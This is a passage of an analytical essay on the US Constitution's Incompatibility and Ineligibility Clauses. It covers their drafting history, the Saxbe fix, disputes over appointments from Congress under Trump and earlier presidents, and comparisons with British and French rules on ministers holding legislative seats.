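King's motion failed on a 5–5 tie. According to the Heritage Foundation's essay on the clause, the tie was on the committee's whole proposal, but Madison recorded it as the vote on King's amendment. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina then moved to add offices whose pay had risen during the term, as Sherman had suggested. The five states that had supported King voted in favour. Georgia, which had opposed King, was divided, so the amendment passed by 5 to 4, with Sherman's own state voting against it.

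The result was close to the middle course that Madison had proposed unsuccessfully in June. The incompatibility rule passed without dissent, and Pinckney's version had failed largely because it would have replaced the ineligibility rule.

### What the Ineligibility Clause adds

The Ineligibility Clause bars a senator or representative from being appointed to a civil office if Congress created the office, or if its "emoluments" (pay and other profits) increased, during the term for which he was elected. The bar lasts until that term would have ended, even if he resigns.

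The Ineligibility Clause delayed one of George Washington's Supreme Court nominations in 1793. William Paterson had left the Senate in 1790 to become governor of New Jersey, but his original term ran until 3 March 1793, and Congress had created the federal judgeships during that term. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Ineligibility Clause*, Washington nominated Paterson on 27 February, declared the nomination void the next day, and resubmitted it on 4 March.

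The episode also shows how little the clause may hinder a candidate who is willing to wait. Supreme Court justice Joseph Story, in *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833), noted that it left "in full force every influence" on a member whose term was nearly over. But he doubted that a longer ban would do much good, because patronage could quietly pass to a friend or relative.

Critics wanted a wider rule even during the ratification debates. Patrick Henry objected that members could still take any existing office that became vacant, and conventions in New York, Virginia and North Carolina asked for an amendment covering all civil offices, old and new. Madison replied that a member's chance of getting such an office was too remote to sway him. The U.S. Senate's *Select Committee Report on Amendment to Constitution* (1826) disagreed, arguing that one vacancy could influence many members because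 the danger lay "in the pursuit, and not in the enjoyment of the office". Presidents had also been able to dismiss officers on their own authority since 1789, so they could create vacancies without waiting for someone to die or resign. While Madison was president, the House voted 71 to 40 for a wider ban, three votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

### The Saxbe fix

The part of the clause about pay has caused most of the later trouble. In 1973, President Richard Nixon wanted Senator William Saxbe as Attorney General, but the office's pay had gone up in 1969, during Saxbe's term. Congress cut the salary back to its earlier level, and the Senate confirmed him. Lawyers call this kind of rollback the Saxbe fix.

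Robert Bork, then acting Attorney General, defended the device by appealing to the clause's purpose. The drafters feared that members would vote for higher salaries in the hope of receiving them, and a member who has to accept the old salary gains nothing from the increase.

In 1987, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed with Bork. It concluded that his reading "simply ignore[d] the plain language" of the clause and would leave it with little effect. President Ronald Reagan had been considering Senator Orrin Hatch for the Supreme Court, and the administration treated Hatch as ineligible. Even so, a salary rollback in 1993 allowed Senator Lloyd Bentsen to become Treasury Secretary.

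The Office reversed itself in 2009, after Barack Obama chose Senator Hillary Clinton as Secretary of State. A cost-of-living adjustment had raised the Secretary's pay in 2007, but Congress had cancelled the increase in December 2008. The Office reasoned that the pay had not increased "on net", and found that members of Congress had taken office after such a rollback at least seven times since the Civil War.

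The clause's wording favours the 1987 opinion. Pay that goes up and comes down again has still been increased during the term, and the clause has no exception for a later cut. The opinion's argument from purpose, that rollbacks let presidents tempt legislators with prestigious posts, is less convincing because the drafters deliberately left that temptation in place. If the Secretary of State's pay had stayed the same throughout Clinton's Senate term, Obama could have appointed her without a fix, and the office would have been just as prestigious.

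Bork's argument also has a weak point, because Congress might raise the salary again once the former member is in office. The Office of Legal Counsel saw no danger of corrupt influence in that, because the appointment would already be complete. But a member who expects Congress to restore the salary is not really accepting a lower one. And a rollback cannot help with a new office, since Congress cannot undo having created it during the member's term.

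The courts have not resolved any of this. A Foreign Service officer challenged Clinton's appointment and lost because he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue in federal court. In 1937, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Hugo Black for the same reason. Black had joined the Court from the Senate a few months after Congress improved the justices' pensions.

### Whether the president holds an "office"

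The Incompatibility Clause bars members of Congress from holding an "Office under the United States". Lawyers generally agree that this covers appointed posts in the executive and the judiciary, but they disagree about whether it covers the presidency.

In 2008, when both major parties nominated sitting senators, the legal scholar Seth Barrett Tillman argued that the winner could keep his Senate seat. Saikrishna Prakash sets out the argument and replies to it in *Why the Incompatibility Clause Applies to the Office of the President* (2009). Tillman first claimed that the president holds a "public trust" rather than an office, much as a company's directors are not among its officers. He also claimed that, even if the presidency is an office, it is not one "under the United States".

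Tillman also relied on Washington's conduct. Another clause forbids holders of federal office to accept gifts from foreign states without Congress's consent. Washington accepted the key to the Bastille from the Marquis de Lafayette, a French officer, and never asked for consent. Tillman inferred that Washington did not think he held such an office. Tillman added that presidents commission all officers of the United States but have never commissioned themselves.

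Prakash first cites the text of Article II, under which the president "shall hold his Office" for four years and swears to execute "the Office of President of the United States". On his reading, "under the United States" only distinguishes federal offices from state ones. Lafayette described the key he gave Washington as a tribute from a son to his adopted father, so Washington had every reason to regard it as a personal present. The missing commissions are weak evidence, because the National Archives hold very few commissions from Washington's time even though he probably issued hundreds.

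He then applies Tillman's reading to other clauses that use the same phrase. The Senate can disqualify a convicted official from future office "under the United States", but on Tillman's view that person could still become president. Presidents could also accept foreign money without asking Congress, and a president with a seat in the Senate could vote at his own impeachment trial.

The Heritage Foundation's essay sides with Tillman and cites Story, who also thought that the presidency was not such an office. It relies mainly on the clause that forbids religious tests for "any Office or public Trust under the United States", and argues that if "Office" included elected posts as well as appointed ones, "public Trust" would be redundant. But "public Trust" could still refer to seats in Congress. Both sides have to accept that these are not offices "under the United States", since otherwise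 the Incompatibility Clause would disqualify every member. Prakash can therefore treat the presidency as an office and still give each phrase its own meaning.

The clause's history gives Tillman some support. If its purpose was to stop presidents from using jobs to win over members of Congress, that purpose doesn't apply to a senator whom the voters elect president. Prakash still has the better case, because Tillman's reading requires the Constitution to use an ordinary word in an unusual sense, and he has little direct evidence that anyone at the time understood it that way.

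Past practice doesn't settle whether a president may also serve in Congress. Warren Harding, John F. Kennedy and Barack Obama all left the Senate to become president, but they may have done so for convenience or because people expected it. No court has ruled on the point, although one federal district judge called the idea of a president serving in Congress "bizarre".

### Who enforces the clause

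Congress applies the rule from the moment a member takes the oath. In 1818, the House considered the case of Samuel Herrick, who had won a seat while serving as a United States Attorney (a federal prosecutor). It decided that the ban did not cover a member-elect, and seated him after he had resigned from that job. A winning candidate can therefore keep a federal job until the swearing-in.

The House has also developed a penalty, which the clause does not specify. It has declared many seats vacant after members became active-duty military officers, though not in every case. In 1909, it ruled that a seat was automatically vacant because the person elected to it had accepted an incompatible office before trying to take the oath. In such cases the member loses the seat and keeps the new post, as under Pinckney's proposal.

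The houses have been less strict about the military reserves, whose members serve part-time. An association of reservists opposed to the Vietnam War sued over the 107 senators and representatives who held reserve commissions. A district court ruled that the two positions were incompatible. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), the Supreme Court reversed that decision without settling whether the legislators were breaking the rule. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had sued as citizens and taxpayers with only a "generalized grievance" about the conduct of government.

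Calabresi and Larsen argued in 1994 that *Schlesinger* still allowed a person to object in court if an officer who was also a member of Congress took action against that particular person's life, liberty or property.

*United States v. Lane* (2006) bore them out. Senator Lindsey Graham, a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, sat as a judge on the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals. He was on a panel that reviewed an airman's conviction, and the airman asked for his recusal because of the Incompatibility Clause. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the higher military court, held that a member of Congress cannot hold the judgeship at all, and it invalidated the panel's proceedings.

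Graham kept his Senate seat and stayed in the Reserve until 2015, although he apparently did not sit on any more panels. The ruling concerned his work as a judge, so it did not decide whether a reserve commission alone breaches the clause. That question is hard to bring to court because a member of Congress who only attends reserve training does not harm anyone in a way that would let them sue. The House and the Senate are left to decide it, and many of their members held such commissions when the reservists sued.

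### The acting Librarian of Congress

A current dispute began in May 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress. He then tried to install Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, as acting head of the library, which serves Congress. Library staff refused to recognise the officials who arrived with a letter from the president, according to *Library of Congress official Trump tried to fire can keep her job* (Fritze, 2026).

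The Incompatibility Clause does not prevent someone in Blanche's position from running the Library of Congress. He held an office under the United States, but he was not a member of either house, and running the Library would not have made him one. The clause applies only to members of Congress, not to the staff and agencies that Congress relies on.

The litigation has therefore depended on other law. Trump's administration also dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office within the Library, a day after her office released a report on artificial intelligence and copyright. She sued, arguing that the president could not name an acting Librarian and that his choice therefore had no authority to remove her. The administration argues that the Librarian and Perlmutter belong to the executive branch, partly because she performs executive functions such as meeting with foreign governments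 about copyright.

A district court refused to keep Perlmutter in her post while the case continued, but a federal appeals court in Washington restored her by two votes to one. *Donald Trump a interdiction de virer la Gardienne du Copyright des Etats-Unis* (Gary, 2026) dates that order to September 2025. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*, Judge Florence Pan, joined by one colleague, found that Blanche's appointment was probably unlawful because the Senate had not confirmed him as Librarian. She compared Perlmutter's dismissal to a president "trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk".

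On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined for the time being to let the administration remove Perlmutter, and said it was not ruling on the merits. The case was still in the appeals court on 1 October, when Lidgett (2026), in *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*, reported that the administration was again asking the judges to allow her removal. The administration argued that the Supreme Court's decision to temporarily protect Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, did not entitle Perlmutter to stay.

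A rule like Virginia's from 1776 might have covered Blanche, because Virginia's applied to anyone who exercised the powers of two departments, including people who did not sit in the legislature. But a court would first have had to decide whether the Librarian's powers are legislative or executive, which the two sides already dispute.

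## What the American ban changed, and how it is avoided

Calabresi and Larsen gave the Incompatibility Clause a C+ as a rule against corruption. They thought it had helped change why people enter Congress, since few members today are there mainly to get rich through an executive appointment. They also credited the rules that Congress creates federal offices, that the Senate must approve senior appointments, and that the president cannot confer titles. They marked the clause down because a president can still reward members by giving jobs to people close to them.

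### How many members get executive posts

Their evidence includes counts by political scientists. In *Men Who Govern* (1967), David Stanley and colleagues examined 1,567 appointments to senior posts by five presidents, from Franklin Roosevelt to Lyndon Johnson. About 6 per cent went to former members of Congress, who made up 16 per cent of cabinet secretaries but only 1 per cent of deputy administrators of agencies.

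Linda Fisher and Janet Martin later put the average for the next four presidents, Nixon to Reagan, at 1.5 per cent. Their figure covers fewer posts and only people who came straight from Congress, so it does not show that presidents had lost interest in legislators. George H. W. Bush, a former representative, then put six former members of Congress in his cabinet.

These studies show how many posts went to legislators, but a member deciding whether to court the president would care more about his own chances of getting one, which were poor. Stephen Frantzich followed 357 representatives who left the House between 1966 and 1974. Four received executive appointments and three became federal judges, a total of about one in fifty.

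These numbers don't measure how anyone voted. The researchers counted only people who got posts, so they missed the members who hoped for one and never got it, which was the group that worried the Senate committee of 1826. The counts also can't distinguish a member who changed his votes to please the president from one the president chose because he already agreed with him. Calabresi and Larsen cite research showing that politicians who want a particular office behave differently in the one they have, but they admit that nobody has a good way to measure how much this affects legislation.

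The clause may not be the cause of the low numbers, either. Calabresi and Larsen mention in a footnote that executive posts have become much less desirable since the eighteenth century. A member who does not want a post has no reason to trade votes for it, even without the clause.

By December 2024, Donald Trump had picked seven people whose last significant public service was in the House for cabinet-level positions in his second administration, according to Axios (2024), which called this a "historic rate". The figure counts choices rather than confirmed appointments, and some of his choices from the House fell through, including former representative Matt Gaetz, who withdrew from consideration as attorney general.

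Marc Molinaro, a Republican representative, told Axios that many House members had been the first to endorse Trump and had stayed loyal. John Ratcliffe fits that description. Michigan Public's *Here's who Trump has picked as cabinet members and key advisers* (2024) calls him an outspoken supporter of Trump in the House. He left the House to become Director of National Intelligence in Trump's first term, and Trump later chose him to run the CIA. Lori Chavez-DeRemer fits it less well. She became labor secretary even though she had been one of the few House Republicans to endorse a bill making it easier for workers to organise (Fortune, 2024). By April 2026 she had left the post, and Republican senators wanted a permanent replacement (Everett, *Republicans want Trump to move on Cabinet vacancies*, 2026).

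### The price of an appointment

A member of Congress who joins the executive branch loses her seniority and other political resources along with her seat. Calabresi and Larsen think this discourages members from trading votes for jobs. A member who sides with the president against her constituents takes a risk, because he may never reward her and they may vote her out.

The president is also worse off, because he loses a supporter in Congress. Shortly after the 2024 election, Trump chose Representative Elise Stefanik of New York as ambassador to the United Nations. Amiri and Mascaro (2025), in *White House withdraws Rep. Stefanik’s nomination for UN ambassador*, describe her as one of his least controversial choices. A Senate committee approved her in late January, but the nomination then stalled because House Republicans had 218 members to the Democrats' 213. On 27 March 2025 Trump withdrew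 it, writing that it was "essential that we maintain EVERY Republican Seat in Congress".

If every member voted and the Democrats stayed united, the Republicans could pass a bill with two defectors while Stefanik was in the House, but with only one if she left. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said in February that he needed her there to pass a budget resolution, according to Michigan Public's *Trump pulls Stefanik nomination for U.N. ambassador* (2025). Her seat would have stayed empty until a special election. She had just won it with 62 per cent of the vote, but Trump, who called the decision "politics 101", withdrew her nomination because he did not want to risk losing the seat.

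By then Stefanik had begun a farewell tour of her district, and House Republicans had elected someone else to her leadership post. The ambassadorship later went to Mike Waltz, who had already given up his House seat.

The clause stopped this appointment because the majority was thin. With forty seats to spare, Trump could have appointed Stefanik and hardly missed her vote. How much a president loses by appointing a member of Congress therefore depends on the size of his party's majority, which has little to do with how corrupting the appointment might be.

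How much a party gives up when a member of Congress joins the executive also depends on how the seat is filled. The Constitution requires an election to fill a vacancy in the House, but it lets states authorise their governors to make temporary appointments to the Senate. In March 2026 Trump named Senator Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma as Secretary of Homeland Security. People in Oklahoma politics had doubted that Mullin would give up his seat, according to NonDoc's *Trump taps Markwayne Mullin for Cabinet, sets up uncertain Senate race* (2026). But state law required the governor to appoint a replacement within 30 days, and the governor said he wanted a conservative who would support Trump. The seat was up for election that year anyway. The Senate confirmed Mullin the same month by 54 votes to 45, according to CBS News' *Markwayne Mullin confirmed as DHS secretary in 54-45 Senate vote*. His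 party gave up much less than it would have with Stefanik.

### Jobs for other people

Rufus King objected that, under the ineligibility rule, a member would seek an office for his son or brother instead. His objection applies equally to the clause. Calabresi and Larsen name 22 spouses of current or former members who had held federal posts, most of them under Reagan, Bush and Clinton. Elizabeth Dole, the wife of Senator Robert Dole of Kansas, served as secretary of transportation and later of labor. Wendy Gramm, also married to a senator, chaired the agency that regulates futures trading. Clinton made Senator Edward Kennedy's sister ambassador to Ireland, and Senator Howard Metzenbaum's daughter took charge of regional operations at the Environmental Protection Agency.

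Some of the people named are poor examples of patronage. At least two of the spouses were married to people who had already left Congress, so had no vote to offer. Colleen Nunn, the wife of Senator Sam Nunn, had resigned from the CIA and turned down other positions to avoid a conflict of interest.

Linda Daschle's appointment looks more like a trade. She became deputy head of the Federal Aviation Administration in 1993, the year her husband, Senator Tom Daschle, cast a key vote for Clinton's budget. But Clinton and Senator Daschle were both Democrats, so the senator may well have supported the budget anyway.

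Calabresi and Larsen call their evidence anecdotal and do not claim that these people were unqualified. Attorney General Janet Reno was wary when the White House was, in her words, "pushing a senator's wife on me" as head of antitrust enforcement. She later said she had learned how able the candidate, Anne Bingaman, was. Because so many couples now have two careers, a rule against appointing spouses would also exclude many people who had earned their jobs.

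Elbridge Gerry replied to King that members would try harder for themselves than for their relatives. That is less true of spouses than of sons and brothers, because couples usually share an income. Gouverneur Morris's point about relations applies to spouses too, since a president who appoints a member's wife may keep a grateful supporter in Congress. The clause makes members harder to appoint but not their families, so it may push some patronage towards the families.

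Giving jobs to congressional staff is another possible way to buy votes in Congress. The Washington Post counted 118 former Democratic staff members in the Clinton administration in April 1993, including 37 in the White House. Another 38 had followed Les Aspin, Lloyd Bentsen and Mike Espy from Congress to the departments they now ran. Those 38 are weak evidence of vote-buying, since their old bosses no longer had votes in Congress. They look more like the staff a new department head usually brings along.

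Congress may also gain influence over the executive when its staff take jobs there. A 1981 study by Robert Salisbury and Kenneth Shepsle, which Calabresi and Larsen cite, found that members spend time on their aides' careers and stay in touch after the aides leave. A senator whose former aide works in a department has someone there to call. Members can also push for friends and allies to be appointed. Jane Alexander, the actress Clinton chose to head the National Endowment for the Arts, had the backing of the senator and the representative who chaired the subcommittees overseeing it.

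Trades of this kind are hard to document because, as the political scientist G. Calvin Mackenzie observed, neither side has much reason to admit to one. Mackenzie thought a president could occasionally use appointments to win over an important legislator or swing a very close vote, but not to build a majority. Calabresi and Larsen suspect that the clause's biggest effect on patronage may have been to change who receives it.

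A president can also promise a member of Congress a post for later, because a nominee can keep her seat until she starts the new job. Stefanik stayed in Congress for more than four months while she waited for a position that Trump could withdraw at any time. The wait probably made little difference to her votes, since she was one of his strongest defenders long before he nominated her, but a less reliable ally would have had good reason to avoid voting against him.

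A member who is already leaving Congress gives up nothing by resigning. Calabresi and Larsen list several who joined the executive after retiring or losing an election, such as Senator Chic Hecht of Nevada, who became ambassador to the Bahamas, and Representative Patricia Saiki of Hawaii, who then ran the Small Business Administration. Defeated members can still vote until the new Congress begins in January. During that time they no longer answer to voters, and the president may be their best hope of another job in government.

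### Whether the ban strengthened the presidency

Calabresi and Larsen's second, much bolder claim is that the clause made the president stronger and "almost single handedly" prevented parliamentary government in the United States. The drafters had expected it to restrain him by taking away a means of influencing Congress. Calabresi and Larsen were writing partly against a reform group that wanted to repeal the clause so that members of Congress could join the cabinet.

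They argue that the Constitution gives the president little power directly, counting eight powers for him and eighteen for Congress. Most of his strength, in their view, comes from choosing, supervising and dismissing the officials who run the government. He also needs Congress to pass his programme. If members could sit in the cabinet, the most influential would demand the best posts in exchange for their support, and he would have to agree. For example, the chairman of a committee on the armed forces might also be Secretary of Defense. The president could then hardly prepare a budget or propose a policy without the consent of the legislators in his cabinet, and the departments would favour the states and districts of whoever ran them.

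They find support for this in the committees of Congress, which the Constitution does not mention. Calabresi and Wexler restate the argument in *Article I, Section 6* and point out that the committees shadow the departments. The foreign affairs committees watch the State Department, and the judiciary committees watch the Justice Department. On this view, the committees are the beginnings of parliamentary ministries, and would have taken over the departments if their chairmen had been allowed to join the cabinet.

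Nobody can check this directly, because the United States has had the clause as long as it has had a president. The committees are evidence that members want influence over the departments, but not that a chairman would want to run one. He would become a subordinate whom the president could dismiss, so he might prefer to keep criticising from outside.

Other parts of the Constitution also stand in the way of parliamentary government. Voters choose the president separately from Congress, and he stays in office for a fixed term even if Congress rejects his whole programme. Calabresi and Larsen acknowledge this, but reply that the United States could still have become something like France. A French president has his own electoral mandate, but when his opponents control the National Assembly, he loses most of his power over domestic policy to a prime minister whom the Assembly supports. This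 happened to François Mitterrand in 1986.

The French example counts against their argument because France also bars its ministers from sitting in Parliament, and they concede in a footnote that this makes the analogy imperfect. Mitterrand had to share power because his prime minister's government depended on the Assembly's support. American cabinet secretaries do not need Congress's continuing support, and letting them keep their seats in Congress would not by itself have changed that.

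The Stefanik case also complicates the argument. Without the clause, Trump could have sent her to the United Nations and kept her vote in the House. The ban weakened him, as the drafters would have expected. Whether double office-holding helps the president or Congress depends on who needs the other more. Calabresi and Larsen's prediction is most plausible when the opposition controls Congress and can refuse to pass anything until its leaders get posts. Divided control is common. By one count they cite, it occurred in 30 of the 45 years between 1946 and 1992. But a president with a loyal majority might use cabinet posts to tighten his control over it.

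Bruff makes a more modest claim in *The Incompatibility Principle*. He thinks the separate election of the president already ruled out a full parliamentary system, and that the clause ruled out a partial one, in which many or all cabinet members would also sit in Congress. This is much easier to defend, though partly because the clause forbids exactly that arrangement.

Bruff agrees that double office-holding can give either branch power over the other. English kings used it to influence Parliament, and Parliament later used it to control the executive. He believes the American ban keeps one branch's temporary advantage from becoming permanent. In the late nineteenth century, when the presidency was at its weakest, Woodrow Wilson described the American system as "Congressional Government". The presidency recovered under Theodore Roosevelt. The ban was in force throughout, so it cannot explain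 why presidents were weak in one period and strong in the next. But it may have made the recovery easier, because Roosevelt did not have to remove congressional leaders from the cabinet first.

The drafters seem not to have foreseen any of this. Calabresi and Larsen found only one speaker in these debates, Gerry, who mentioned the separation of powers. He warned on 23 June that Madison's proposal would let legislators "share in the executive" or make them too dependent on it for offices. Calabresi and Larsen also say that no one at the Convention feared Congress would force its members on the president. Gerry's remark comes close to expressing that fear, but the other delegates did not take it up.

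### Different people, different loyalties

Bruff thinks the clause matters because it ensures that different people write the laws and carry them out. Madison had argued in *The Federalist* that written boundaries between the branches would not hold unless officials had personal reasons to defend their own branch. Bruff sees the clause as a main source of those reasons, because each branch selects, promotes and dismisses its own people.

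Bruff thinks habit then does much to tie officials to their branch. New officials hear their own branch's arguments every day and soon come to believe them. Members of Congress tend to see the executive as secretive and arrogant, and White House officials tend to see Congress as meddlesome and divided. Government lawyers learn their branch's view of its own powers from earlier legal opinions, and are more likely to win promotion if they defend it. He concedes that this makes it harder for the branches to work together.

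If he is right, requiring a member to resign not only makes an appointment less attractive but also weakens the member's loyalty to Congress. A senator who kept his seat would still have a stake in defending Congress, but one who has given it up depends on the executive for his career. Bruff's example is John Ashcroft, who went from the Senate to being Attorney General. Nobody should have expected him to stay loyal to Congress, Bruff writes, "nor did he." Bruff thinks the drafters understood how easily loyalties shift, since they let people hold the two kinds of office one after the other but not at the same time.

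Bruff derives from this what he calls the incompatibility principle. He wants courts to enforce a strict boundary between Congress and the executive, covering their functions as well as their personnel, and to let Congress arrange most other relations among the branches by statute. The Supreme Court has never interpreted the clause, but Bruff argues that the policies behind it explain most of the cases in which the Court has insisted on a sharp line between branches. The clause alone cannot support his principle, because it forbids a senator to run a department but does not limit how much of a department's work the Senate may do.

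His account of loyalty is plausible, but he supports it mainly with general observation and the careers of a few people. Members keep in touch with their former aides, which suggests that people keep some old ties when they change employers. Party can also matter more than either branch. When Trump asked Stefanik to stay in the House, he described her as "one of my biggest Allies".

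## Countries where ministers may, or may not, keep their seats

British convention requires ministers to sit in one of the two houses of Parliament, or to join one soon after their appointment. A member of France's lower house, the National Assembly, who becomes a minister must give up the seat to a substitute. In both countries the government falls if the lower house withdraws its support, so a country can have parliamentary government with or without an incompatibility rule for ministers.

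### The case for ministers in the legislature

Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, made the classic case for fusion of powers, in which the leaders of the executive sit in the legislature and depend on its support. In *The English Constitution* (1867), he called the "nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislative powers the "efficient secret" of British government. He described the cabinet as a committee that the legislature chose to rule the country.

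Bagehot argued that a government can do little without laws and taxes, and that a British cabinet leads the majority that votes on both. If the majority refuses something the cabinet considers essential, the cabinet resigns or calls an election. An American president in the same position stays in office without the law he wanted. Bagehot thought fusing the two branches also made legislators more careful, because members who bring down a cabinet must then support another one, while members of Congress can block a president's measures and leave him to deal with the results. He also valued being able to change leaders in a crisis, as Parliament did in 1855 during the Crimean War.

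Most of these advantages come from the cabinet's dependence on the majority, and would remain if ministers had no seats. A cabinet can resign after losing a vote in which none of its members took part. Seats keep ministers in daily contact with the legislators whose votes they need, but a constitution can let ministers attend and speak but not vote, as the French and Dutch constitutions do.

Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel under President Jimmy Carter, wanted to bring some of this to the United States. In his 1980 *Foreign Affairs* article "To Form a Government", he complained that presidents could not carry out the programmes they had been elected on. His main example was SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union that Carter signed in 1979 and the Senate never approved. One of several reforms he suggested was that presidents might choose half of their cabinet from their own party's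 members of Congress, who would keep their seats. During the 1980s he led a group that campaigned for constitutional changes, including repeal of the Incompatibility Clause. Calabresi and Larsen say that virtually all discussion of the clause in academic legal writing had come from these reformers, and that they did not fully understand its purpose.

They first reply that ending divided government would not make government more efficient. Cutler's proposal would not have ended it anyway. A president facing a hostile Congress could give cabinet posts to members of his own party, but they would still be in the minority. SALT II is also a poor example, because Carter's party already controlled the Senate. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, and putting a few senators in the cabinet could hardly have secured it.

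Critics of letting members of Congress run departments also object that states and districts would be unequally represented. A state whose senator ran the Defense Department might get more bases and contracts than its neighbours, while a district whose representative was busy running a department might get less of his attention. The objection is fair, but the home state of a powerful committee chairman already has more influence than most, so the change would worsen an existing inequality.

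Another objection is that administration would suffer, because running a large department and representing a state are both full-time jobs. British ministers manage both roles, but Britain spreads the work among far more politicians, with up to 95 ministers in the Commons alone, while the United States has fifteen departmental secretaries. The objection is strong for the biggest American departments and much weaker for a cabinet member with few staff to manage.

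Finally, Calabresi and Larsen repeat their argument that the clause protects the president's independence, which holds best when the opposition controls Congress.

### How Britain limits the number of ministers

After the re-election rule ended in 1926, a member of the Commons could become a minister without facing the voters again. Section 2 of the *House of Commons Disqualification Act 1975* now allows no more than 95 ministers to sit and vote in the Commons at one time. If a prime minister appoints too many, the members who were already ministers may still sit and vote, but the newcomers may not until the number falls. The section does not remove the newcomers from ministerial office. Other parts of the Act exclude civil servants, police officers and members of the regular armed forces from the Commons, so Britain still has a full incompatibility rule for most state employees.

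A separate law limits the number of ministerial salaries. The Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) explain that the maximum had been 109, but every government since 2010 had appointed more ministers than that, 120 on average. The extra ministers were unpaid, and most sat in the House of Lords. The bill raised the maximum to 120 and became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026). The government had 122 ministers that March, two more than the new maximum.

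The change mainly helps ministers in the Lords, where the law sets no limit on the number of ministers. The cap of 95 ministers in the Commons still applies. If the Commons has 95 ministers and all are paid, 25 salaries are left for the Lords, up from 14.

The cap also leaves out parliamentary private secretaries, members of the Commons who work unpaid as ministers' aides. They are not ministers, but they must vote with the government or resign. The Institute for Government's *Payroll vote* counts 61 of them in July 2026, a record. With the 95 ministers, that makes 156 members who may not vote against the government, up from 101 in 1960. They make up 24 per cent of the House and almost half of the 326 votes needed for a majority of all its members.

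No law limits the number of these aides. In 2010 a Commons committee recommended limiting ministers and aides together to 15 per cent of the House, or 98 members. With 95 ministers, that would leave room for three aides. The next year the committee suggested that only secretaries of state, the most senior ministers, should have an aide.

Prime ministers have created other unpaid roles that carry a looser expectation of loyalty. In August 2025 the government had 16 Labour trade envoys, who promote British exports, and 27 "mission champions", who help ministers with long-term goals. The Institute for Government estimated that the wider group had 171 members that month. Three Labour members had lost their envoy posts in July after voting against the government's bill on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit.

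An envoy has no ministerial salary to lose, so if the threat of dismissal works, it is probably because envoys value the work itself, access to ministers and the hope of promotion. Reformers in the 1690s also feared that hope. The 1975 Act does not reduce the number of members who want to be ministers, though it limits how many can be ministers at once.

These totals overstate how much the posts affect votes. Nearly all of the 156 belong to the governing party and would support it on most questions anyway. The posts matter most when the party is split, because a quarter of the House would have to give up a position before joining a rebellion.

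### Why France separated ministers from Parliament

The English and American reformers wanted to protect the legislature from the executive. The French rule of 1958 had almost the opposite purpose, which was to protect governments from a legislature that had kept overthrowing them.

Hourquebie's *Les fondements historiques et juridiques de la Ve République*, a collection of teaching documents, reprints a count of French governments by the political scientists François Goguel and Alfred Grosser. They counted 119 between 1876 and the spring of 1958, excluding the Vichy years, and these lasted less than eight months on average. Many ministers returned in the next government. Goguel and Grosser thought ministers tried not to offend parts of the opposition because they might soon need its support for another post.

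At Bayeux in June 1946, Charles de Gaulle called for the legislative, executive and judicial powers to be clearly separated and strongly balanced. He did not think an executive could be united if it came from the parliament it was supposed to balance and if each minister was a party's delegate. He returned to power in 1958, and Article 23 of that year's constitution bars members of the government from holding a seat in parliament or any public employment, and from any professional activity (*Titre III et titre IV de la Constitution de 1958*). Michel Debré, who led the drafting, presented the ban as one of the measures needed to change political habits, according to an article in Revue Politique.

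Marcel Prélot, a senator who wanted to repeal the ban, set out three arguments for it in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois constitutionnelles* (1967): one based on the separation of powers, one practical and one political. The practical argument was that a minister had too much to do and needed protection from local and party demands. The political argument, which he thought the most pressing in 1958, concerned ambition. Under the old system, a deputy who helped to bring down a cabinet could take a post in the next one and keep his seat. Under Article 23, he would lose his seat if he took the post, and might have neither once the new cabinet fell.

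French governments lasted longer after 1958, but the ban was only one possible cause. The new constitution also made it harder to pass a motion of censure, the vote that forces a government out, and from 1962 presidents usually had a majority in the Assembly. Recent events suggest that the majority mattered more than the ban. The Assembly brought down Michel Barnier's government in December 2024 and François Bayrou's in September 2025, while the ban, in Article 23, was still in force.

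The rule did not create a separate class of ministers either. In the elections of March 1967, all but two ministers stood for the Assembly. Prélot observed that ministers who had given up their seats kept looking after their constituencies, which he thought only natural, and that one called himself his constituency's "moral deputy". Ministers who had never been in parliament began to seek local office and then a seat. Prélot was arguing for repeal and did not identify the ministers he described, but the number who stood in 1967 supports his account. His committee backed repeal almost unanimously, yet Article 23 survived.

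### Substitutes, and the return of former ministers

In France, each candidate for the National Assembly runs with a named substitute, who takes over the seat if the deputy joins the government. The government therefore keeps the vote. A French president would not have had Trump's problem with Elise Stefanik, whose House seat would have stayed empty until a special election if she had joined his administration.

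The substitute originally kept the seat until the next general election. A minister who left the government before then could regain the seat only if the substitute resigned and the former minister won the by-election. The law gave the former minister some protection by forbidding the substitute to stand against him at the next election. Prélot compared the substitute to someone holding disputed property until its owner returned.

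A constitutional amendment in 2008 made the replacement temporary. Under the organic law of January 2009 that implemented it, the substitute gives the seat back one month after the minister leaves the government. In *Amendement N° 23*, Le Roux proposed for the Socialist group that a former minister's refusal to return should trigger a by-election, arguing that voters should be able to punish the refusal.

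The change removed most of the risk that the drafters of 1958 had relied on. A deputy who becomes a minister now gives up his seat only temporarily, and can be back in parliament a month after the government falls. He still cannot vote in the Assembly while he is a minister, so no one governs and sits there at the same time. But the rule now does much less to deter deputies from bringing down a government in the hope of joining the next one.

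### The vote of July 2024

France's parliamentary election, which ended on 7 July 2024, left no party or alliance with a majority. President Emmanuel Macron accepted the resignation of Gabriel Attal's government on 16 July, but its ministers stayed on to deal with routine business. On 18 July the new National Assembly met to elect its president, who chairs its sittings. Several ministers who had just won seats voted in that election.

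A French organic law of 1958 delays the ban on holding both offices until one month after a deputy joins the government, and forbids him to vote during that month. But the ban does not take effect if the government resigns before the month is over. That exception helped the ministers' case for voting, since the Assembly had only just been elected and their government had already resigned. Their opponents answered that anyone still running a ministry was a member of the government, whatever its formal status.

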